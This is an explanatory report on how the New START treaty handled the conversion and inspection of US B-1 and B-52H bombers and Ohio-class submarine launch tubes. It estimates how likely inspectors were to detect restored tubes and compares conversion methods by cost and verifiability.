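| Later inspections | For the rest of the treaty's life | A chance to check that the item was still converted |

In an exhibition, the owner showed an item to the other side's inspectors. The owner had to hold one for the first converted item of each type, whichever procedure it had used. If it had devised its own procedure, it had to hold the exhibition in addition to any demonstration in the BCC. The owner invited the other side and chose the time and place. Exhibitions did not use up any of the other side's inspections.

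An exhibition mainly produced a list of distinguishing features, the recorded physical differences that would later let inspectors tell a converted item from an unconverted one. The owner declared these features in advance and supplied a photograph of each. Inspectors compared the photographs with the item itself, and could measure the features and ask for a better picture. For submarine tubes, the owner also had to show an unconverted tube so that inspectors could see the difference. The photographs then went into the official report of the visit.

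After the exhibition, when inspectors checked a converted item again or checked the next one of the same type, they looked for the features on the list. This made their work quick and consistent, but any weakness in the original list carried over to later checks. If a listed feature was only loosely connected to the item's ability to launch a missile or carry a nuclear weapon, inspectors could find it in place every time without learning whether that ability had returned.

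An exhibition also had no pass-or-fail result. Inspectors could record what they had seen and note questions or ambiguities, but they could not reject the conversion.

### The 30-day window

New START had two kinds of inspection. Type One inspections took place at operating bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. Type Two inspections covered other sites, such as storage and repair facilities, and each side also used them to confirm conversions and eliminations. Each side could carry out up to eight Type Two inspections a year, with no more than two at the same facility.

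The notice of completion opened a 30-day window for a Type Two inspection. During that time, the owner had to make a converted submarine available at a submarine base. For a converted bomber, the owner had to move it to a viewing site and keep it on the ground. This kept the aircraft out of service until the other side had had a chance to see it.

An inspection team of up to ten people gave at least 32 hours' notice of its arrival in the country, but could wait until after it landed to name the site, with a four-hour deadline. The host then had an hour to impose restrictions at the site and 24 hours to bring the team there. At a submarine base, the host could not then move the relevant submarines away or into dry dock, or install or remove equipment on the converted tubes. Without these restrictions, a crew could have used the journey time to remove prohibited parts.

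At the submarine, inspectors could watch without interruption while the crew prepared the tube for viewing. They could view and measure its interior, check that components needed for a launch were missing, and confirm each listed distinguishing feature. At a bomber, they could read the aircraft's identification number and look for the listed features. The visit could last up to 12 hours, or 20 if both sides agreed. Inspectors could not take their own photographs, but if a question about an object remained open, the host had to photograph it on request.

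For most converted tubes, a Type Two inspection was the most thorough look the other side got, because the team could examine every tube still within its window. The quota made it difficult to see them all. American ballistic missile submarines use two bases, Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington State, so Russia could make at most four of these visits a year to both bases combined. If the United States had converted tubes on seven submarines in a year, Russia could have examined them all only if some of their windows overlapped at the same base. Each visit also used up one of Russia's eight Type Two inspections, which it needed for storage sites, repair facilities and eliminated silos as well.

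### Later rechecks

After 30 days, inspectors had less access to converted items. They could examine a converted tube on a ballistic missile submarine only during Type One inspections, whose main purpose was to check the number of missiles and warheads at a base. Each side could carry out ten of these inspections a year and could visit no more than two bases twice in the same year.

On a visit to a submarine base, the team could pick one missile and count its warheads. It could also pick one converted tube to inspect, but only on the same submarine. This limited the disruption to the base, since the crew had to prepare just one submarine. But a team that wanted to check a suspect tube also had to do its warhead count on that submarine.

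The rules guarded against attempts to fool the inspectors during a visit. Inspectors could examine everything the crew removed from a converted tube, to make sure that it was neither part of a missile nor equipment that would have allowed the tube to launch one. On the four SSGNs, American submarines that the Navy had converted to carry cruise missiles, inspectors could also check that the tube's inability to launch ballistic missiles didn't depend on anything the crew had installed during the preparations. Otherwise a crew could have fitted a temporary obstruction just before the inspection.

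Each of the four SSGNs had its own exhibition. Afterwards, Russia could inspect these boats only six times over the remaining life of the treaty, and no boat more than twice. During each inspection it could look into two tubes, and in exchange it gave up its right to inspect an ordinary empty tube.

At an air base that housed both nuclear bombers and converted ones of the same type, inspectors could choose up to three nuclear bombers and two converted bombers to inspect. During the negotiations, the United States said it would keep both kinds of B-52H together for the foreseeable future. If a base had 20 converted bombers and the Air Force had secretly restored one, a team that chose two at random would have had a 10% chance of picking it.

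Once a side had converted every bomber of a type, the treaty no longer covered that type, and bases that held only those aircraft became "formerly declared facilities". Negotiators wrote this rule with the American B-1B in mind. Russia could then make one Type Two inspection a year at either of the two B-1B bases and look at three aircraft. The United States had to provide the tail numbers so that inspectors would not accidentally examine the same bombers every year.

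Inspectors could not publicly disclose what they saw unless both governments consented. Outsiders who want to know how convincing the conversions looked must therefore rely on what the two governments chose to release.

### The Vandenberg silos and the sealed bombers

The treaty dealt with two unusual cases in separate agreed statements. They show alternatives to the standard sequence of notice, exhibition and recheck.

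Before New START was signed, the United States had converted five ICBM silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch missile defence interceptors. The treaty banned further conversions of this kind but accepted the existing five. In return, the United States had to exhibit them once within three years of the treaty's entry into force, to give assurance that they could not launch ICBMs and to record their distinguishing features. Russia could then request one more exhibition, which the United States had to hold within 30 days.

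So the agreed statement let Russia view these silos twice over the life of the treaty, and Russia could choose when to make the second visit. That was limited checking, but there were only five silos and they could not move. Between exhibitions, Russia could watch the site by satellite for construction work or the delivery of a large missile. The ban fixed the number of silos, so Russia also knew how many to watch.

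The other case concerned nuclear bombers in storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. The Air Force had not converted these bombers, and they still counted toward the limits, but many were awaiting elimination or conversion. Crews had closed the aircraft's panels, doors and other openings to protect them from dust, damp and heat. Opening every weapons bay for each inspection would have undone this work.

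The solution was tamper-proof seals. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, the United States had to hold an exhibition at which inspectors could choose one stored bomber of each type and look inside its weapons bays. They could view the rest from the outside. The inspectors then put their own uniquely marked seals on the weapons bays. On later visits they only needed to check that the seals were intact. If they found a damaged seal, they could look inside that bomber's bay and replace the seal.

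An inspector who relies on distinguishing features compares an item with the owner's description, and the comparison is valid only at the moment of the visit. An intact seal gives evidence about the whole period since the last visit, and the inspecting side controls the seal. A seal cannot show that the contents were harmless when it was applied, so inspectors first looked inside some of the bays.

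The treaty made no similar provision for converted submarine tubes or for bombers that kept flying. Seals suit an aircraft that sits undisturbed in the desert, but maintenance on a working bomber or submarine would break some of them, and each broken seal would require another inspection.

### The odds of finding a restored tube

By February 2018 the United States had converted four tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, or 56 in total. We can estimate from the inspection rules how likely Russia would have been to notice if the Navy had secretly restored some of them.

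Suppose that Russia used both of its repeat visits on the two submarine bases, for a total of four Type One inspections there in a year. On each visit, the team picks one of the 14 submarines at random and then one of its four converted tubes. Each tube has a 1-in-56 chance of selection, so if the Navy has restored *r* tubes, the team has an *r*/56 chance of finding one on each visit. The chance that it finds at least one in four visits is 1 − (1 − *r*/56)⁴.

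| What the Navy has restored | Chance of discovery in one visit | Chance in four visits |
|---|---|---|
| One tube on one submarine | 2% | 7% |
| All four tubes on one submarine | 7% | 26% |
| One tube on every submarine | 25% | 68% |
| Two tubes on every submarine | 50% | 94% |

If all four tubes are restored on one submarine, each visit has a 13 in 14 chance of missing that submarine, and four visits in a row miss it about 74% of the time. If one tube is restored on every submarine, it doesn't matter which submarine is inspected, and each visit has a one in four chance of finding the restored tube.

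These figures look low for the smaller violations, but those also bring the least military benefit. A Trident II missile can carry up to eight warheads, so four extra missiles would add at most 32 warheads to a permitted force of 1,550. A country that wanted a substantial advantage would have to restore many tubes, and the risk of discovery would rise with each one. The risk would also grow over time. If one fully restored submarine stayed in service for two years, inspectors would have about a 45% chance of finding it in eight visits.

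The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every submarine is equally likely to be in port and to be chosen, and the split between the two bases makes no difference.
- Each choice is independent of the earlier ones. If the team never picked the same submarine twice, its chance of finding the fully restored one would rise slightly, from 26% to 29%.
- The restored tubes stay restored throughout the year.
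- An inspector who looks into a restored tube always recognises it.

The assumption about submarines in port is the weakest. The host had at least 32 hours' warning that a team was coming, and restrictions on moving submarines began only once the team had named the base. A cheating navy could have sent the restored submarine to sea in the meantime. The team could go elsewhere or go home without losing an inspection if fewer than 30% of the base's deployed missiles were present, but one missing submarine would not have brought the share that low. If the host cheated carefully, the true odds for a single submarine could be well below 26%.

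Other assumptions in the calculation understate a cheat's risk of being caught. It assumes that inspectors chose submarines at random, though satellite pictures of unusual dockyard work or other intelligence could have led them to a particular one. It also covers only one year's Type One visits and leaves out the more thorough Type Two inspections after each conversion.

### The end of inspections

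All of these figures depend on inspectors making the visits. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. The United States had completed its reductions about two years before the suspension.

The treaty let a party temporarily exempt a facility from inspection in exceptional circumstances. According to the State Department's analysis, the negotiators had in mind cases such as an air base supporting a military operation or a site damaged by a natural disaster, and agreed that exemptions should be infrequent. Russia invoked this provision for all of its facilities in August 2022, six months before it suspended its participation in the treaty.

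New START remained in force until February 2026, so for almost six years Russia had a legal right to recheck the American conversions but made no visits. Its satellite images could still show whether a submarine was in dry dock or a bomber had moved, but not whether the launch equipment had been put back inside a closed tube.

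## Converting bombers: the B-1 and the B-52H

START I defined a converted bomber by what it could no longer carry. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* required the owner to modify the weapons bays inside the fuselage, and to either modify or remove the external joints that hold weapons or pylons (the mounts from which weapons hang).

How much the owner had to change depended on what the bomber was to become:

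- If the bays and joints could no longer carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the aircraft was still a nuclear bomber, but an American one now counted as one warhead instead of ten.
- If they could no longer carry any nuclear weapon, the aircraft left the central limits and joined the group capped at 75.
- If they could no longer carry any weapon for use against targets on the ground, the aircraft became a training bomber or a "former heavy bomber", such as a tanker.

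The converted bomber then went to the viewing site, still without flying, for a 20-day inspection period. Its status changed only when inspectors had finished or the 20 days had run out, whereas a bomber being destroyed left the count as soon as its tail was removed. The negotiators evidently considered a removed tail stronger proof than a modified weapons bay. New START was more lenient and allowed the count to change before an inspection.

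### Why bombers are the hardest case

New START did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional weapons on deployed ballistic missiles. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the treaty counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as a warhead, even one carrying a conventional weapon. An owner converting a silo or a submarine tube therefore had to show only that it could not launch a ballistic missile, which is a very large object.

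A bomber counted only if it was equipped for nuclear bombs or nuclear missiles. To convert one, its owner had to show that it could no longer use nuclear weapons, even though it could still drop conventional bombs from the same bays and pylons. A nuclear weapon needs particular signals from the crew before it will work, so a nuclear bomber has switches, connectors and wiring that a conventional one doesn't need. Removing them leaves the aircraft looking almost the same.

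New START's wording also made this kind of conversion easier to defend. START I required the bays and joints to be incapable of "carrying" nuclear weapons, whereas New START required the bomber to be incapable of "employing" them. A bomber whose bay could still hold a nuclear missile might meet the New START requirement if the crew had no means of arming the missile.

The Congressional Research Service describes three ways to meet New START's test. The owner could modify the weapons bays and the external attachments for pylons, modify all the launcher assemblies (the equipment that holds and releases weapons), or develop its own procedure. New START replaced START I's term "attachment joints" with "external attachments". According to the State Department's analysis, the broader term let an owner alter other parts of the attachment instead of the joint.

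If a country kept both nuclear and conventional bombers of one type, the two had to be distinguishable. Under New START, this depended on all their functional and external differences taken together. It was enough for inspectors to be able to see those differences during a visit, even if satellites could not detect them.

### The B-1 and its covers

The United States stopped equipping its B-1 bombers with nuclear weapons while START I was in force, but did not convert them under the treaty's procedure, so each B-1 still counted as one delivery vehicle and one warhead. Because each bomber added so little to the totals, conversion would have gained little, and START I prohibited returning a converted bomber to the nuclear role.

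The United States did have to show that the B-1 was not a cruise-missile bomber, because it would then have counted as ten warheads. The American and Soviet ambassadors Brooks and Nazarkin had settled this in an exchange of letters, and START I's data annex recorded the distinguishing features. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004), from a session of START I's compliance commission, lists them:

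- The B-1 had no large vertical blade antenna on top of the fuselage near the middle of the wing.
- On each side of the fuselage, covers closed off five or seven of the joints for cruise-missile pylons. The United States had to attach these covers by "a process equivalent to welding".
- The bulkhead between the forward and intermediate weapons bays was still where the factory had put it. The bay doors were all 4.56 metres long, and the bay was too small for a long-range nuclear cruise missile.

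One more joint on each side stayed open, because ground crews also used it to jack up the aircraft.

START I did not define "a process equivalent to welding", and this became a problem when the United States replaced the covers. In March 2004 the American delegation explained that the crew took off the covers, spread metal epoxy, a strong glue, on each cover and on the aircraft, and pressed the covers back into place. The crew then added rivets to the oblong covers and bolts to the circular ones, and painted them. The United States held that epoxy and fasteners together met the treaty's requirement.

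This method fits the word "welding" only loosely. The crew began by removing the existing covers, so covers could evidently be removed when there was a reason to. The paint also hid the epoxy, which did the most to make the new covers permanent. The American delegation acknowledged that inspectors would see oblong and circular covers. Inspectors could confirm that each cover was present, but they had to rely on an American briefing to know how the crew had attached it.

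To resolve the issue, the United States offered to let inspectors see the whole fleet. It would send a schedule within 30 days, and the inspections would begin within 60 days of the schedule's receipt and end within another 90. In about six months, inspectors could visit every B-1 base, hear how the crews had done the work and examine each aircraft present. The United States would explain why any bombers were absent, and inspectors could see those on later visits. None of these inspections would count against the treaty's quotas. They would have been much more thorough than the later checks under New START, which relied on small samples.

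The United States also promised to send a diplomatic note before modifying the covers again, unless a safety problem left no time. It said it had no plans to return the B-1 to a nuclear role, and that if it ever restored the pylon joints, it would do so at a major repair facility for heavy bombers. That would have helped satellite analysts somewhat, because a programme to restore the fleet would have brought many B-1s to a known site, although bombers also go to such sites for ordinary repairs.

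All of this evidence concerned cruise missiles. The covers and short bays did not rule out that a B-1 could drop a nuclear bomb, so the United States had to do more under New START.

### Removing the whole type

New START's First Agreed Statement covered the B-1B, the version in service. It gave the United States a year from the treaty's entry into force, until 5 February 2012, to exhibit a converted aircraft. Any B-1B converted before the exhibition would qualify if it had the distinguishing features recorded at the exhibition. B-1Bs converted later would go through the standard procedure.

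After the last B-1B was converted, the treaty would no longer cover the type, and Russia could no longer look at B-1Bs during Type One inspections. It would keep only its yearly visit to either Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota or Dyess Air Force Base in Texas.

The State Department expected the United States to finish soon after the treaty entered into force. By 2024, only the B-2 and B-52H fleets could still carry nuclear weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute study *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024).

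Converting a whole type makes cheating easier to recognise. If no B-1B may be nuclear, nuclear equipment on any B-1B is a violation, and an inspector does not need to know which aircraft it is. The owner also has no legitimate reason to train B-1B crews for nuclear missions or to keep nuclear spare parts for the aircraft. In return, Russia accepted much less access.

### The B-52H: a switch, a box and some wiring

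Until 2015 every B-52H could carry nuclear weapons. The United States then converted some of them to conventional-only aircraft to get under the New START limits, which made the B-52H the only American bomber fleet with both types.

The most detailed public list of the changes comes from Russia. In December 2018 the Russian government sent the United States a letter complaining about the American conversions, and the *Wall Street Journal* obtained and published it the following month. The War Zone's *What It Will Take To Make The Entire B-52 Fleet Nuclear-Capable* quotes the passage on bombers. According to the letter, the United States had declared that its crews would:

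1. remove the nuclear code enabling switch and the interconnection box;
2. fit an inhibitor plate for the switch;
3. remove the relevant cable connectors;
4. cap the relevant bundles of wire.

Russia had an interest in making the work sound slight, but it was describing an American declaration to the US government, which could easily have refuted an invented list. The War Zone considers the description consistent with what experts have said. One of them, the former B-52 pilot Mark Gunzinger, thought the necessary wiring was probably still in the aircraft. The letter also suggests this, since wires that had been removed would not need to be capped.

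Judging by the names of the parts, the switch presumably lets the crew send the code that enables a nuclear weapon, and the plate blocks the place where the switch was. Removing the connectors and capping the wires would then break the circuit between the crew's controls and the weapon.

None of the four steps changes the size of the weapons bay or removes a pylon. The B-52H is certified to carry only one nuclear weapon, the AGM-86B cruise missile, and a converted aircraft could probably still hold it. This capability would have been hard to reconcile with START I's rule on carrying nuclear weapons. Under New START, the United States could argue that a crew with no means of enabling the missile cannot employ it.

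An inspector can check each of these steps by seeing that the switch is missing, the plate is in place and the caps are on the wires. Confirming that the signal has no other route is much harder, because a second cable or a replacement box could be behind a panel. Ruling that out would take wiring diagrams and electrical tests, but New START's procedures for a converted bomber consisted mainly of looking at the listed features.

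Russian inspectors attended the exhibition of the first converted B-52H in 2015, and Russia later said that they could not verify the conversion. In *After New START*, Scappatura and Tanter (2026) think the complaint referred to the lack of an agreed way for inspectors to test whether certain electronic equipment in the weapons bay worked.

### The missing antennas

Converted B-52Hs also look slightly different from the outside. Nuclear-capable aircraft have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage, and the converted ones do not. Scappatura and Tanter call this antenna the "New START fin".

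They used it in a visual guide to the fleet, which matches photographs with the numbers on each aircraft's nose and tail and gives a confidence level for each classification. Many of the photographs came from American military websites and aviation photographers. The guide is for people in countries that host the bombers, such as Australia, where the United States plans to base up to six B-52Hs at Tindal, in the north. American policy is to neither confirm nor deny that an aircraft is carrying nuclear weapons, so the hosts may not know whether a visiting bomber could use them.

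A missing fin marks a bomber that the Air Force has declared converted, and outsiders can use this to check the declared totals. It provides no evidence about the switch or the wiring, because a government that secretly restored a bomber would leave the fin off.

### Joint basing

New START normally prohibited a country from basing nuclear and non-nuclear heavy bombers together. The treaty documents do not state the reason, but separation makes cheating riskier. A base with only conventional bombers has no need for nuclear weapons, crews trained to use them or equipment to load them, so any sign of these would be suspicious.

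The Third Agreed Statement made an exception for bombers of the same type, which let a country keep nuclear and converted aircraft together until it had converted the last nuclear one. The United States could therefore convert part of the B-52H fleet without setting up a separate base for the converted aircraft.

In return, when Russian inspectors came to a joint base, the United States had to tell them the number and type of converted bombers there and mark those aircraft on the site diagram. The pre-inspection restrictions on nuclear bombers also applied to the converted ones.

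These rules helped Russia keep track of the aircraft, but joint basing still weakened the evidence from their surroundings. Because 46 B-52Hs stayed nuclear, the Air Force had a legitimate reason to keep spare switches, trained technicians and working procedures for the same equipment it had removed from the others.

### 41 converted aircraft or 30

Published accounts give two figures for converted B-52Hs, 41 and 30. Both are correct, because 41 is the total the United States converted and 30 includes only those in active service.

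| Where the converted B-52Hs are | Number |
|---|---|
| Active fleet | 30 |
| Long-term storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base, Arizona | 10 |
| Lost in an accident | 1 |
| Total | 41 |

The United States declares 76 B-52Hs in its active fleet, 46 of them nuclear-capable and 30 conventional-only. It declares another 11 in storage, ten of them converted, and the Air Force has dismantled the other. Scappatura and Tanter add one lost aircraft to the 40 declared conversions to reach 41, so the total is their own tally and does not come from an official table. The lost bomber is probably the one destroyed on Guam in May 2016 after an aborted take-off, since the conversions had begun by September 2015. The Air Force completed them by March 2017.

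From 2017 to 2020 the active fleet had only 29 conventional-only B-52Hs, because accidents had left it one aircraft short. The Air Force filled the gap with a bomber from storage, and the fleet has been at full strength since March 2021. The replacement moved one bomber from the second row of the table to the first and left the total at 41.

The stored bombers also show why an owner might prefer conversion to elimination. The Air Force retired 13 B-52Hs to storage in 2008 and 2009 and has since returned two to service, after lengthy restoration, to replace lost aircraft. It could not have done this if it had cut off their tails. Nuclear bombers in storage at Davis-Monthan still counted as deployed under New START, but converting them let the United States remove them from the count and keep them as spares.

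New START counted one warhead per bomber, but a converted B-52H could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles if the United States restored its nuclear capability. The treaty's totals therefore understated the nuclear capacity that restoring a bomber would add.

### How the two conversions compare

The B-1 column lists the features recorded under START I, which showed that the aircraft could not carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The B-52H column covers the New START conversion as Russia described it.

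| | B-1 | B-52H |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Covers held by epoxy and rivets or bolts; bays too short for the missile | Small parts removed; wires capped and probably still in place |
| Visibility from outside | Covers and bay doors, at close range | No antennas on the rear fuselage |
| What an inspector could confirm | The covers are in place and the bay doors are 4.56 metres long | The switch and connectors are missing; the plate and caps are in place |
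| What an inspector could not confirm by eye | How the crew attached the covers under the paint | That no other circuit could do the same job |

The length of the B-1's bays is the best single piece of evidence in the table. An inspector can measure a bay door with a tape, and the result shows whether a missile of known size will fit. To fit a longer missile, the owner would have to move a bulkhead, which is structural work. The covers are weaker evidence, but they still block where the pylon would go.

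Assessing the evidence that a B-52H has been converted requires knowing how its nuclear control system works. The United States knew which circuits mattered, but Russian inspectors had to take the American list of parts largely on trust, so even an honest and complete conversion could leave them unconvinced.

The United States could not easily have used the B-1's method on the B-52H. The B-1's short bays were part of its original design, so the Air Force lost nothing by leaving the bulkhead in place. Shortening the B-52H's bay or removing its pylons would probably have left it unable to carry some of the conventional weapons that the Air Force had kept it to carry.

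## Converting submarine launch tubes: the SSGNs and the Trident boats

The United States converted submarine launch tubes in two ways. Its 18 Ohio-class submarines originally had 24 Trident missile tubes each. On the four oldest, which became the SSGNs, the Navy refitted every tube for another purpose, mainly carrying cruise missiles. On each of the other 14, it disabled four tubes and kept 20 for Trident II missiles. Russia accepted the first kind of conversion but objected to the second.

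### How a Trident missile leaves its tube

A Trident II is more than 13 metres long and about two metres wide, and it weighs almost 60 tonnes. If its first-stage motor lit inside the tube, the exhaust could wreck the submarine, so the motor lights only after steam pressure has pushed the missile out of the tube and clear of the water. A gas generator makes the steam by burning a solid charge to boil water.

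A tube cannot launch a missile without a gas generator to push it out. But a Trident II would still fit in the tube after the generator is removed, and if other tubes on the submarine stay in use, the boat keeps the computers and trained crew that a launch requires. Each gas generator also works only once, so the Navy must already be able to install a new one after every launch.

Some submarine missiles do not need a gas generator. A reader who commented on Podvig's *New START controversies* (2018) pointed out that the tubes for Russia's RSM-54 missile have none, which is presumably why New START's elimination rule for submarine tubes requires removing gas generators only "if applicable". To convert an RSM-54 tube by removing parts, Russia would have had to choose a different part.

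### Four boats refitted for cruise missiles

A 1994 American review of nuclear policy recommended a force of 14 Trident submarines instead of 18. The four oldest boats could serve about 20 more years if the Navy refuelled their reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Without new fuel, they would have had to retire between 2003 and 2005. The Bush administration at first asked for money to convert only two, but Congress added enough for all four.

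Each boat kept its 24 large tubes, but the Navy changed what they held:

- Tubes 1 and 2 became chambers through which special forces can leave the submarine underwater.
- Tubes 3 to 24 hold seven Tomahawk cruise missiles each, for a total of 154. The crew can also use tubes 3 to 10 for special forces equipment, which leaves room for 98 missiles.
- A fire control system for cruise missiles replaced the one for Tridents.

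According to *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020), the United States shortened and narrowed the tubes, and Russia acknowledged that this left them verifiably unable to launch ballistic missiles. Presumably the original tubes stayed in the hull and the new fittings took up the space inside them.

The work took 32 to 37 months per boat. It began on the first boat in November 2002 and ended on the last in December 2007. The programme cost about $4.0 billion, or $1 billion per boat, but this is a poor guide to the price of converting a tube because it included refuelling the reactors, modernising other systems and making room for 66 special forces personnel. Since scrapping the four boats would have cost about $440 million, the Congressional Research Service put the net cost of keeping them at about $890 million each.

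### The "phantom warheads"

START I had no procedure for converting submarine launch tubes, and its elimination procedure would have left nowhere to put the cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service explains that each SSGN therefore still counted as carrying 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece. Together, the four boats counted as 96 missiles and 768 warheads, almost 13% of the American limit of 6,000 warheads, even though they carried no nuclear weapons.

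American analysts called these "phantom warheads". They would have been a bigger problem under START II, a 1993 treaty that never entered into force, because it would have limited each side to 3,500 warheads. At four warheads per missile, the SSGNs would have counted for 384 of these, or about 11%. The United States could have asked Russia to exempt the boats, but the Congressional Research Service thought Russia would probably refuse or want something significant in return.

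The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited only operationally deployed warheads, which in the American view avoided the problem. But START I stayed in force, and the SSGNs continued to count under it until it expired in 2009.

New START's Second Agreed Statement resolved the matter by not counting the 96 tubes. However, the United States had to exhibit all four boats by 5 February 2014, three years after the treaty entered into force, and then accept up to six inspections, with no more than two per boat.

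This exemption was valuable because the 96 tubes, if counted as empty launchers, would have taken up nearly all of the 100 places for non-deployed launchers and bombers.

Russia received fairly limited access in return. It could view two tubes per inspection, and at most 12 of the 96 over the life of the treaty. It could use this right only if an SSGN was at a submarine base during a Type One inspection there, and the SSGNs were often away. The Navy planned deployments of more than a year, with two crews taking turns, and wanted two of the four boats forward deployed at all times. The two boats home-ported at Bangor operated from Guam.

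Still, the small number of inspections was probably enough. To cheat, the Navy would have had to strip out the cruise missile fittings and put back a Trident fire control system, and the original refit had kept each boat in a shipyard for well over two years. Satellite images could have shown a long shipyard stay, even if they could not show the work inside.

Under the agreed statement, the same procedures would apply if either side later refitted another ballistic missile submarine for cruise missiles. The two governments would agree in the BCC on the number of inspections.

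### Why each Trident boat lost four tubes

In April 2014, the United States had 886 launchers and bombers and had to remove 86 from the count to meet the limit of 800, according to The Moscow Times' *US Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers Under Treaty With Russia* (2014). It planned to remove 56 of these by disabling four tubes on each submarine. The figure of 886 evidently left out the old silos that the Air Force was already filling in.

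| | April 2014 | Planned for February 2018 | Of these, deployed | Of these, non-deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 454 | 454 | 400 | 54 |
| Submarine tubes | 336 | 280 | 240 | 40 |
| Nuclear bombers | 96 | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 886 | 800 | 700 | 100 |

The American Forces Press Service's *Pentagon Officials Announce U.S. Strategic Force Structure* gives the planned totals for ICBM launchers and submarine tubes, and Parrish's *DOD Officials Update Congress on Nuclear Weapons Program* gives the figures for non-deployed items. The plan reached both limits exactly. The 40 non-deployed tubes correspond to two submarines with 20 tubes each, since only 12 of the 14 boats are deployed at a time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Sets Numbers for New START*.

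The United States could instead have retired some submarines, but each retirement would have removed 24 tubes. Retiring two boats would have left 288 tubes, eight too many for the plan, and retiring three would have left 264. More importantly, retiring boats would have put the missiles on fewer submarines. If the Navy had retired two and still had two others in overhaul at any time, the remaining ten boats with 24 missiles each would have carried 240, the same number as 12 boats with 20 each.

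With 12 boats, the Navy can cover more patrol areas, and an enemy that sinks one destroys 20 missiles instead of 24. Elaine Bunn, a Pentagon policy official, cited "flexibility, survivability [and] responsiveness" to Congress as reasons for the force plan as a whole. She also noted that the plan preserved the ability to add weapons later on land, at sea and in the air.

The Navy lost little firepower by giving up the tubes. When the submarine *Alaska* returned from a patrol in 2017, it was probably carrying 20 missiles with 88 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is an average of 4.4 warheads on missiles that can each carry eight. Those 20 missiles had ample room for the warheads that four more would have carried at that average. The treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads constrained the submarine force much more than the number of tubes did.

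Even so, the tube reductions were among the first cuts to weapons in active use. In January 2014, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told Defense One (2014) that the American reductions had not yet affected the number of delivery vehicles in the war plan. The Pentagon had concentrated on eliminating weapons it had already retired.

### What the Navy did to the 56 tubes

Under New START, elimination was poorly suited to a submarine that was staying in service. It required the owner to remove the launch tube's hatch, and the Navy would have had to reseal the opening before the boat could dive. Conversion did not require removing the hatch. The treaty's Ninth Agreed Statement confirmed that an owner could convert individual tubes on a submarine and keep missiles in the others.

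New START lets a party convert a launch tube by shrinking it, removing components critical for a launch, or using a procedure of its own. The United States used the second method on the Trident boats. As Podvig understands it, crews took out the gas generators and bolted the tube covers shut. Vaddi and Acton describe removing components to disable the launcher and fixing a steel closure to the top of each tube. The accounts differ slightly about the top of the tube, but the bolted cover and the steel closure may be the same part.

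The closure that kept seawater out of a converted tube also hid the empty space where the generator had been. New START required the owner to convert a tube in a way that let the other side confirm the result. But Vaddi and Acton report that the United States was unwilling to let Russian inspectors verify that the components were gone, and that Russia argued the closure stopped its inspectors from confirming that the tube could not hold or launch a missile.

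Inspectors could not watch the work in a shipyard either. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that a submarine in conversion or overhaul was still listed at its home base, to avoid shipyard inspections. The two sides did not think they could adequately protect sensitive equipment and technology in shipyards, and they considered satellites generally good enough for monitoring submarines. Satellites are reasonable for tracking where a submarine is, but they don't help much in confirming that a part is missing from the bottom of a tube.

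### Schedule and cost

The Navy planned to begin in 2015. The treaty data gave outsiders a way to follow its progress, since each finished boat reduced the declared number of tubes by four:

| Date | Boats finished | Tubes disabled | Tubes still in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work began | 0 | 0 | 336 |
| March 2017 | 9 | 36 | 300 |
| September 2017 | 14 | 56 | 280 |

The middle row is based on a Federation of American Scientists estimate that nine boats appeared to be finished and 20 tubes remained to be disabled. Kristensen (2018), in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, found that the Navy disabled those 20 tubes, on five submarines, in the six months to September 2017. Two of the five were in dry dock for refuelling. The United States reached the limit about five months before the deadline.

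The Washington Free Beacon reported in April 2014 that the changes to American forces were expected to cost about $300 million, mostly for the submarine tubes. If "mostly" means at least half, the tubes would have cost between $150 million and $300 million, or roughly $2.7 million to $5.4 million each. These are planning figures, and the final cost may have differed. They are still small for work on a ballistic missile submarine, and together with the pace of the last six months they suggest that disabling four tubes was a modest job.

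### Concrete and the buoyancy objection

Podvig suggested that if the United States wanted the tubes to stop being counted, it should do something more permanent and "pour concrete in them or do something similar". This would be a version of the first permitted method, because the concrete would make the tubes too short for a missile.

A reader objected that concrete would affect the submarine's buoyancy. A submerged submarine has to weigh about as much as the water it displaces, so a large change in weight is a problem. Podvig replied that the Navy would not have to fill the whole tube.

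Rough arithmetic supports Podvig. A solid block of concrete the size of a Trident II would weigh about 110 tonnes, nearly twice as much as the missile. Four such blocks would make the submarine more than 200 tonnes heavier than it was with four missiles. If the Navy filled each tube only halfway, the concrete in each would weigh about 55 tonnes, close to the weight of the missing missile. The space above it would be about seven metres high, too short for a missile more than 13 metres long.

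The Navy had to make up for the missiles' weight whichever method it chose. Taking out four missiles removes almost 240 tonnes, which the boat needs ballast to replace. Concrete in the tubes could have served as part of that ballast, so buoyancy alone does not rule it out. Its weight would sit lower in the tube than the missile's had, so naval engineers would still have had to check the boat's balance and the strength of the tube's supports.

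### How the methods compare

| | Refit to a smaller size, as on the SSGNs | Partly fill with concrete | Remove components and close the top, as on the Trident boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Probably high, though the SSGN programme gives no separate figure for the tubes | Probably moderate; the material is cheap but the work needs a shipyard | About $2.7 million to $5.4 million per tube, as planned |
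| Effect on the submarine | The tube can serve another purpose | The tube becomes ballast | Small, but the boat needs ballast for the missing missile |
| What an inspector can check | The size of the space inside | The depth of the space inside | The missing parts, if the owner opens the tube |
| What stands in the way of reloading | The new fittings inside the tube | Tonnes of concrete | The closure and the missing parts |

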